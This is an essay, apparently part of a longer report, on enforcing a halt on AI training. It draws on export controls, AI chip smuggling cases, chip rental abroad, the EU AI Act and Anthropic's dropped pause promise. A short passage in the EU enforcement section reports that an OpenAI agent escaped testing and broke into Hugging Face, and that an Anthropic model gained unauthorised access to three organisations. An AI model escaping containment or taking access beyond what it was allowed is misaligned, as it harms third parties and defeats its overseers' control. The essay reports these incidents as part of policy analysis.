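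Bonn would have risked much more by putting pressure on Gaddafi. Szatkowski (2013), in *Gaddafis Libyen und die Bundesrepublik Deutschland 1969 bis 1982*, shows from foreign ministry files that Libya supplied 15 per cent of West Germany's oil imports in 1981, and that West German firms won orders worth about 5 billion marks there in the first four months of that year. The finance ministry wanted to limit state guarantees for this trade, but the foreign ministry blocked this, even though Libyan troops were occupying about half of neighbouring Chad. Gaddafi also had three West Germans in prison, and the ambassador believed he wanted to exchange them for a Libyan convicted of murder in Bonn. Stopping one small company was a minor concession by comparison, and it would have pleased the Americans.

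When OTRAG left, some of its engineers stayed behind, according to the Wisconsin Project, and NTI reports that most of the equipment and the local staff remained available to Libya. b14643.eu describes an unlawful seizure of the equipment in 1983. Kayser had an interest in presenting the loss as theft, because that made him look like a victim rather than a supplier. Either way, the company lost the equipment, and a Libyan court was unlikely to order Gaddafi to return it.

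The accounts also differ on what Libya gained. In the version favourable to Kayser, the equipment was of little use without his know-how. NTI reports that in 1987 Libya absorbed the remains of the project into a secret programme for a missile with a range of 300 to 700 kilometres. It thinks Libya probably also used OTRAG's designs in the Al-Fatah, a missile meant to fly 950 kilometres. The Al-Fatah failed badly in tests in 1987 and 1993, and none of the missiles Libya built itself ever entered service. Kayser therefore seems to have been right that Libya could not finish the work, but Libya did gain trained people and a design to pursue for years. It gave up its longer-range missiles only in December 2003, in the same announcement that ended its nuclear purchases.

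OTRAG closed without putting a satellite into orbit. *The dictator's rocketeer* (2025) argues that opposition from West Germany, East Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union did as much to defeat Kayser as any technical faults, and that he nearly succeeded. The first claim is convincing, but the second overstates his progress, because he had planned an orbital rocket for 1981 and his first rocket had climbed 20 kilometres at most.

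An AI company could lose more to its host than OTRAG lost to Libya, which kept some hardware and an unfinished design. A government that broke with a frontier developer could keep the data centre and the model weights, which would work without the people who had trained them. The developer might still have its own copy of the weights, but neither it nor its home state could make the host delete the copy it had kept.

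### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Ozga lists OTRAG's Libyan test among the events that alarmed the United States about the spread of missiles. The others were a South Korean missile test in 1978, an Iraqi attempt to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India's launch of a satellite rocket in 1980. The Reagan administration took up the problem. On 16 April 1987, seven governments, including West Germany's, released common guidelines for missile exports under an arrangement called the Missile Technology Control Regime.

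Its strictest controls apply to complete rockets able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and to their main subsystems. The weight reflects an expectation that a new nuclear state's first bombs would be heavy, and the distance reflects the size of the regions where such a state might use them. Members should nearly always refuse to export these items, and should never export factories for making them. A second category covers less sensitive parts and materials, many with civilian uses, which members may sell if the importing state gives guarantees about their use. In 1993 the members extended the presumption of refusal to any missile they judged was intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whatever its size.

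Calling a rocket a satellite launcher does not exempt it, because the guidelines leave national space programmes alone only "as long as such programs could not contribute to nuclear weapons delivery systems", and almost any launcher could. Kayser's orbital rocket would have far exceeded the limits. Had the regime existed in 1976, West Germany would have been expected to refuse him permission to ship it to Zaire and, a few years later, to supply Libya with a rocket factory. The ordinary parts would have been harder to control, since pipeline tube and wiper motors are sold everywhere. A licensing office would have had to concentrate on the guidance system and the engines' thrust chambers, which were among the few parts made specially for the rocket.

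The guidelines are a voluntary understanding between governments and impose no duties on companies directly. Each government applies them through its own export law and decides its own cases. Ozga notes that they are not binding and provide no collective response to a violation. They affect a company when it applies to a member government for an export licence, or should have applied. An engineer who moves to a non-member state and teaches people there to build rockets is arguably transferring technology, but whether he commits an offence depends on the law of the country he left. If he builds the rocket from local parts, no shipment crosses a member's border, and the non-member state has no commitment to stop him.

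*Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight*, a 2025 journal article, treats the regime as a direct response to the risks OTRAG had raised and presents the company as an early sign of how hard it is to regulate non-state actors. The regime dealt with those risks much better than it dealt with the difficulty of regulating non-state actors. The closest thing to a penalty was a 1990 U.S. law that imposed sanctions when sellers outside the regime supplied controlled goods to buyers who were also outside it. The United States had used the law six times by early 1994.

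Even within a member state, the guidelines depend on local prosecutors to enforce them. The German engineer Walter Ziegler became a leading figure in Libya's missile work after OTRAG left. According to NTI, he used two Munich companies and letter-box firms in Malta, Luxembourg and London to smuggle out steel alloy tubes for missile casings and fuel tanks, navigation equipment, and transmitters for tracking test flights. German investigators began looking into him in the mid-1990s. After several unsuccessful investigations, prosecutors indicted him in 1998, eleven years after West Germany helped found the regime.

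## Smuggled AI chips and data centres rented abroad

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has extended the controls several times since. Chinese developers still wanted the chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Smugglers have moved them through shell companies and false buyers, much as Khan's middlemen moved centrifuge parts and Walter Ziegler used letter-box firms to supply Libya. Other developers found it easier to rent the same chips in data centres outside China, which American law largely allowed until November 2026.

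### Two smuggling cases

Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hao Global had almost no assets of its own. A prosecutor quoted by the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025) said Hsu funded the scheme with more than $50 million in wire transfers traced to China, some from a logistics company in Hong Kong.

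Several companies shared the work. FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* describes one group that bought chips from American suppliers and another that disguised and repackaged the shipments, which went to China, Hong Kong and other restricted places. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) reports that the same investigation later led to the arrests of Benlin Yuan, a Canadian who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, a Chinese national who owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that both conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026. The prosecutor called his conviction the first in an AI chip diversion case.

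Hsu's backers needed an American front because suppliers could sell to an American company without an export licence. A seller that used Leybold's questionnaire would have had good reason to stop the sale, because Hao Global's orders were too large for its finances.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan alleged a scheme more than fifteen times as large. They charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle servers worth about $2.5 billion to China, Fortune (2026) reported. They also charged the general manager of its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and an outside "fixer", Ting-Wei Sun. They did not charge Supermicro, which told Reuters that it had cooperated with investigators (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis).

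eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* sets out the route alleged in the indictment. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a South-East Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers containing Nvidia chips. Supermicro shipped the servers to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm took them out of their packaging, put them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. According to the news site Claw Times, servers worth $510 million went this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

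The same site reports that the defendants allegedly put dummy servers in Company-1's storage to satisfy Supermicro's compliance staff, and again when an American export officer came to inspect. A register of chips, which some draft treaties propose, would make this deception harder, because an inspector could compare each machine with its record. As of March 2026, Liaw and Sun had been arrested and Chang was a fugitive. Liaw left Supermicro's board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). A week after the first indictment, prosecutors charged three other people over servers that were probably also Supermicro's, as CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reported.

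If the allegations are true, Company-1 played the part that Dubai's trading companies played for Khan, with Taiwan as an extra stop. But Khan's middlemen lied to manufacturers, while here a senior insider allegedly helped deceive his own company's auditors.

### How many chips

The court cases give only a lower limit on the size of the trade. An H100 or H200 sold for roughly $25,000 to $40,000 in those years, so Hsu's $160 million would have bought about 4,000 to 6,400 chips. A server with eight such chips, or eight of the newer B200s, cost roughly $300,000 to $500,000. At those prices, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would represent about 40,000 to 67,000 chips.

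The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because analysts have to infer such totals from press reports, resale offers and the few cases that reach court. The Supermicro allegations make the low end look too low, since one group of defendants may have moved several times 10,000 chips in two years.

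These numbers matter because training needs many chips at once. In 2024 Haydn Belfield put frontier training runs at 10^26 operations (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, a plausible working rate, a run of that size would take about 30,000 H100s 100 days. It would have needed several times as many chips as Hsu's case involved. The Supermicro servers would have been enough if one developer had received them all, though smuggled goods tend to be scattered among many buyers.

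### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer could train a model on rented chips in another country and download the finished weights, so no chips had to enter China. American export rules covered the sale or transfer of chips, but an operator in Malaysia that rented out time on its chips had not sold or transferred them.

The rules covered purchases by Chinese companies outside China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most American export controls, confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), a licence requirement dating from November 2023 still applied to foreign subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in China. A Chinese firm's Singapore office therefore needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, but not to rent them. In the same guidance, the Bureau (2026) said that genuine data-centre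 operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop their existing work.

Large Chinese companies used this route. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese internet group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, rents its training compute and favours overseas providers, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026).

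Moonshot's release of a strong new model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 drew Washington's attention to Chinese firms' legal rental of Nvidia chips, and by August an American agency was mapping the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In early November Moonshot was still looking for more chips to rent, this time in Europe. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, wrote that American law still left cloud companies free to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for running its models but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

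Renting had advantages over smuggling. The tenant got working clusters with power, cooling and technicians, and nobody risked prison. However, the operator could cut the tenant off.

Meanwhile, the United States was loosening some limits on direct sales. Terms in the Federal Register (2026) from January allow licences for some chip sales to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen remote users. Companies therefore had less reason to smuggle or rent any chip they could now get with a licence.

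### Buying access to American models

Foreign subsidiaries also gave Chinese companies a way to use American AI models. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. But that list restricts the Pentagon's purchasing, and export law did not stop American companies from selling AI services to the subsidiaries.

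Google permitted use in Singapore and Hong Kong, on terms that banned distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). OpenAI served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thought it could enforce its protections, and suspended users linked to Alibaba when it suspected them of distillation. Anthropic was stricter about Chinese customers but still had trouble identifying them. In June 2026 it told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with its model Claude.

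The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware market, where companies set up subsidiaries abroad to get round one country's export controls. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, reached European customers this way. The comparison fits subsidiaries, but the spyware market has no real counterpart to distillation. A distiller can copy much of a model's capability through ordinary customer accounts, without obtaining its weights, and so needs fewer chips to catch up.

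### The licence rule of November 2026

The US government closed much of the rental route on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force. The bureau issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen such an arrangement before (*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

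Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore. The bureau decides applications case by case. It exempted recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

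*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, which would need more than four years at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations. This is low enough to cover many data centres that only run finished models for Chinese customers, as well as those used for frontier training.

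The rule also deals with some ways round it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that bought chips for a permitted purpose needs a licence if it later rents them to Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". But the rule combines only linked sites, so a developer may still be able to rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators, if it can train on them separately.

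A separate provision requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. Host governments face pressure as well as companies, because those that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or a worse status under American export rules. Malaysia was planning to alert its data centres within days about firms on American blacklists, according to a headline in The Business Times.

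Control over chips gives Washington authority over cloud companies it could not otherwise reach. An operator in Johor is not ordinarily subject to American regulators, but it needs American-designed chips to expand. A company that already had all the chips it wanted, however, could ignore a warning about future exports, at least until its equipment fell too far behind. The rule also cancelled an earlier regulation, never enforced, that would have controlled exports of some model weights, so weights trained abroad remain as easy to send home as before.

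Morrison Foerster also notes that the bureau made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals by Chinese companies. The government may not accept that all of these rentals were lawful, although it took no action against them for years.

The rule would restrict an American holdout much less than it restricts Moonshot. The licence requirement for the five countries exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports, and the data-centre provision covers only customers from embargoed countries and Macau. An American developer that rented a cluster in Johor to escape a halt at home would therefore face fewer obstacles than a Singaporean competitor. To stop it, Washington would have to make the licence depend on what the customer trains, and on how much, whatever its nationality. The data-centre provision could be redrafted that way with little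 new administration, because operators must already identify their customers and find out how much computing power they use.

### The effect on Moonshot

Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal in the week of the announcement. It had planned to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times quotes a late-October price of $7.72 an hour for one kind of Blackwell chip. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,200 chips for a year, far more than the new threshold allows without a licence.

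People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Faisal reports that its next model, Kimi K4, may not appear until the middle of 2027. Unnamed people made these forecasts within a week of the rule taking effect, and a company in Moonshot's position has reasons to complain loudly. It may also get licences, find unconnected operators or rent more Chinese-made chips. But Moonshot dropped the Indonesian deal before any regulator had told it to, which is better evidence than the forecasts.

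Z.AI, a rival Chinese developer, is a less clear-cut case. It missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and expected the chip rule to push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the two measures as jointly constraining Chinese developers, so a slowdown in Chinese releases during 2027 would not by itself show how much the rule had contributed.

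The change has also affected data-centre operators. Some in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones, The Business Times reported, and the rental price of that Blackwell chip fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November. The fall is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though one month's price change is weak evidence.

Even a fully effective rule would only slow Moonshot. A six-month delay per model matters a good deal in a race between companies, but an agreement to halt has to prevent the forbidden training run entirely.

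### Chips compared with centrifuge parts

Belfield counted between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, but only one to three at many steps in the AI supply chain. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government would therefore need to ask very few companies to find out where advanced chips come from.

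When suppliers refused to sell centrifuge parts, Khan's network could have them made in a small workshop such as SCOPE. Such a workshop could not make an H100, so chip smugglers can only divert chips that a known manufacturer has already made and sold. Each smuggled chip therefore has a lawful first owner and, in principle, a paper trail.

But the supply chain widens quickly after the factory. Nvidia's chips go to server makers, distributors and resellers, and then to customers in dozens of countries. Hsu bought from American suppliers, not from TSMC. Belfield's count therefore measures how easily governments could cut off production or attach conditions to it, but it is a much weaker guide to how easily they could follow a chip after its first sale. Export officers at that stage see as little of the whole trade as the officers who handled Khan's orders did.

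Smuggled chips are harder to detect in transit than once they are running. A centrifuge rotor has few uses, and a specialist who opened the right crate would recognise it, but a server bound for China looks the same as one bound for a bank in Jakarta. A large cluster uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as usable now for finding big facilities, though it cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation. Software that examines a cluster's activity has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the operator cooperated, and nobody has tested it systematically against operators who disguise their work.

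A developer does not need to hide a rented cluster. Moonshot could have used a data centre known to its neighbours, its host government and Nvidia, and until November American officials could not easily have stopped it. Libya had to conceal its centrifuges because it had promised not to keep undeclared ones. Chinese developers had made no comparable promise, and neither had the countries that housed the chips.

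Intercepting a single shipment does less damage to a buyer of AI chips than to a buyer of centrifuges. Libya needed every type of centrifuge part, and without the rotors the rest of its order was useless. A chip buyer who receives half of an order can still train a smaller model or take twice as long. Frontier projects need more and more chips, however, and nobody could smuggle as many as a leading training run may need by 2030, or run them unnoticed. Belfield projected that such a run could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100) and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

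Centrifuge designs stay useful much longer than chips. The technology Khan stole was still valuable to Libya a quarter of a century later. Old chips go on working, but a developer who relies on them falls behind as competitors buy faster ones, so smugglers have to keep supplying new generations. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that even a crude old nuclear weapon transforms its owner's position, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how good it is.

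That short shelf life helps export controls today, because a country that stops receiving chips loses ground each year. A halt would weaken this effect. If the leading developers stopped training, a holdout with old chips would no longer keep falling behind, and a cluster bought before the halt could be enough to overtake everyone who had complied.

### Fewer chips for the same result

Critics of chip controls object that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input as indispensable as enriched uranium is to nuclear weapons. It also argues that the dominance of a few chip companies is temporary, that Chinese firms will learn to make their own chips, and that large-scale smuggling already shows that the controls are leaky. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly or if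 developers learned to spread training over many sites.

There are signs of such improvements. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Z.AI published its own comparison while its larger model was late, but gains of this kind are common in the field.

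The objection is more convincing as a warning about later years than as a description of the present. If algorithms could already replace chips, Moonshot would not expect its release cycle to double, and Alibaba would not have needed a cluster in Johor. Better algorithms also help developers with many chips, so they do not by themselves close the gap between a company with 30,000 chips and one with 300,000.

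For a halt, the size of the smallest cluster able to do something dangerous matters more than the gap between companies. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, the run that took 30,000 H100s for 100 days would need 15,000 after one year and fewer than 4,000 after three, about as many as Hsu's shell company bought. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on training and look for smaller and smaller clusters, which are cheaper to smuggle and easier to hide.

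They could in theory build the limits into the chips instead. Ansari surveys designs that would count a chip's operations and stop it when its licence ran out, and finds none ready. Estimates in the literature are 18 months to four years for development and another four years for such chips to become widespread. He warns that chip-making may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. Chips sold before the limits are introduced, including those already smuggled, would not have them.

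## Meta, Anthropic and commitments that companies may decline

American chip rules applied to Chinese developers whether or not the developers agreed, so they had to find ways around the rules. Other AI commitments apply only to companies that accept them, so a company can hold out by refusing. In July 2025, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, refused to sign a European code of practice for AI developers. Similarly, in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its own promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind.

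### What the European code adds to the law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which users can adapt to many tasks. All developers of these models must document how they built them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also "assess and mitigate" risks to society at large. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* gives the threshold for the most powerful models as 10^25 operations of training compute, a tenth of the figure Belfield used for frontier runs in 2024. It adds that the law does not specify how to assess or mitigate the risks, which left developers unsure whether they were complying.

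The code, published on 10 July 2025, fills that gap. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. Its transparency chapter provides a standard form for describing a model, and its copyright chapter explains how to set up a policy that complies with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories agree, among other things, to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable.

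The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and that Google signed while warning of unintended consequences.

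Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The objection about going beyond the Act has some merit, because detailed guidance on a vague duty is bound to add to the text. The objection about uncertainty is weaker, because the code was meant to reduce uncertainty that the Act had caused. Meta could also have signed only the chapter it could accept, as xAI did.

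The refusal changed little in law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance by other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta is like a state with a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. The basic duty applies to the company, but it has not accepted the more detailed way of showing compliance.

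Even the code's details affect companies that rejected it. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, expects developers either to have signed the code or to have complied with all three chapters in some other way, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. Meta therefore gave up the benefits of signing but still has to do most of the work.

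### Access to the European market

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Moving to another country, as OTRAG did, would therefore not exempt a developer. The EU can regulate a company that sells in its market without controlling the company's home state, staff or chips.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require safety measures, and make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

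A fine threatens a large company like Meta less than losing the European market would. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so the maximum fine would have been about $5 billion, while Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has committed hundreds of billions to AI infrastructure. Nearly a quarter of Meta's revenue comes from Europe, but most of that is advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and the power to withdraw a model does not cover the rest of a company's business.

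The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. It sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 24 August 2026, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

The first investigations concern two companies that signed the code. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings, the first under these rules, could open that month or in January, according to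 *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Signing the code did not protect the companies from investigation or guarantee good behaviour. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May.

The AI Office is small for the task. It had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more. The companies also have the backing of a powerful home government. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said in an interview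 that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commerce too (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

### Models kept off the market

A company can avoid the AI Act by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024, when it withheld its image-processing Llama models from European users, citing unpredictable regulation. The Act's usual effect is milder. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks late while companies finish compliance work.

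Publishing a model's weights also weakens the EU's power, because anyone can keep a copy after the developer withdraws the model. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, but did not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's obligations under the Act depend on that choice, because a genuinely open model is exempt from some of the documentation. This probably overstates the difference, because the Act denies the exemption to models that pose a systemic risk, and a model as capable as Meta describes would almost certainly be above the threshold for that category.

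The biggest gap is models that companies train but never sell. The Commission maintains that the duties of advanced developers apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on this. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. Other lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

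The Commission's reading is reasonable for a model that a company plans to offer to European customers, since a regulator could hardly judge its safety without asking how the company trained it. It is much less convincing for a model that never leaves the company, because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a product makes sense only if somebody can buy it.

A developer can use a model it keeps to itself for many things, such as writing software or helping to design its successor. It also doesn't need sales to pay for training if its investors are patient. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion by the following spring without selling anything.

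Under the current AI Act, market access would therefore be a poor way to enforce a halt. The Act also sets no upper limit on training, and passing 10^25 operations only brings extra duties. The EU could adopt a stricter rule barring all of a company's products if it trained above the agreed scale anywhere in the world. Google and Meta could not easily ignore that, but a developer without European customers could. A home state has more direct power over such a company, as the United States showed in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

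### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, the company committed to pausing both development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment was not required by law, and no outsider could enforce it.

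On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise. Anthropic argues in the new version that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

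Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provision for outside review. The policy now separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do itself, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, with the same structure.

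Anthropic's old policy required it to stop if a model crossed a threshold, unless it could be certain the model was safe. An Anthropic board member defended the change as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators acted. *The Voluntary Brake*, a critical commentary in The AI Monitor, counters that a voluntary commitment works only as long as the company consents to it.

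The defenders are right that one company stopping alone might achieve little, but this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic already had larger rivals. The promise was easy to make then because the dangerous levels were still some way off, and it would have become hard to keep just as it began to matter. The argument about pace is also weaker for a company near the front. If a laggard stops, nobody else needs to slow down, but if a leader stops, the others have one fewer rival to race and come under pressure to explain why they are continuing.

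GovAI notes that policies of this kind influenced laws in California, New York and the EU. California's law makes the promises partly binding, since a large developer can face a civil penalty for breaking its own published safety framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic's change.

### Two developers deciding whether to stop

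Anthropic's reasoning can be tested on a simple case. Suppose two rival developers, A and B, both have safeguards that have become inadequate. Without knowing what the other will do, each must decide whether to stop training. The following numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for most of the argument.

A developer that continues gains 3 from better models and higher revenue. A developer whose rival continues loses 2 in customers and staff, whether or not it continues too. If either continues, each also bears a risk of disaster that it values at minus 4. This risk is the same if both continue because, on Anthropic's argument, a second unsafe developer adds little to the danger the first has created.

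| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: −1 |
| **A continues** | A: −1, B: −6 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If A expects B to continue, A should continue too, because losing 3 is better than losing 6. If A is sure that B will stop, A should stop, because 0 is better than minus 1. Two developers who distrust each other can therefore both continue and lose 3 each, although both would prefer that both stop.

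Let *p* be the probability that B stops. A's expected result is −6(1 − *p*) if it stops and −*p* − 3(1 − *p*) if it continues, so stopping is better for A only when *p* is above three-quarters. A statement of good intentions from B may not make A that confident, but a promise that a government would enforce, with inspections to catch cheating, could. Nothing else about A's situation has to change for both to stop, and each developer then ends up 3 better off than if both had continued.

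That result depends on how much a developer values being ahead. Suppose that continuing brings a gain of 5 instead of 3, so that continuing alone is worth 1 and continuing together is worth −1 to each developer. If B made an enforceable promise to stop whatever happens, A would be tempted to continue, because it would get 1 instead of the 0 it gets when both stop. B would have to promise to stop only if A does, or somebody would have to bind A as well. If A trusts that B will stop, any penalty above 1 for continuing will make A stop. If A expects B to continue, the penalty has to exceed 5, and A then obeys and ends up with −6 while B continues. A home state that imposed a halt only on its own companies would put them in this position.

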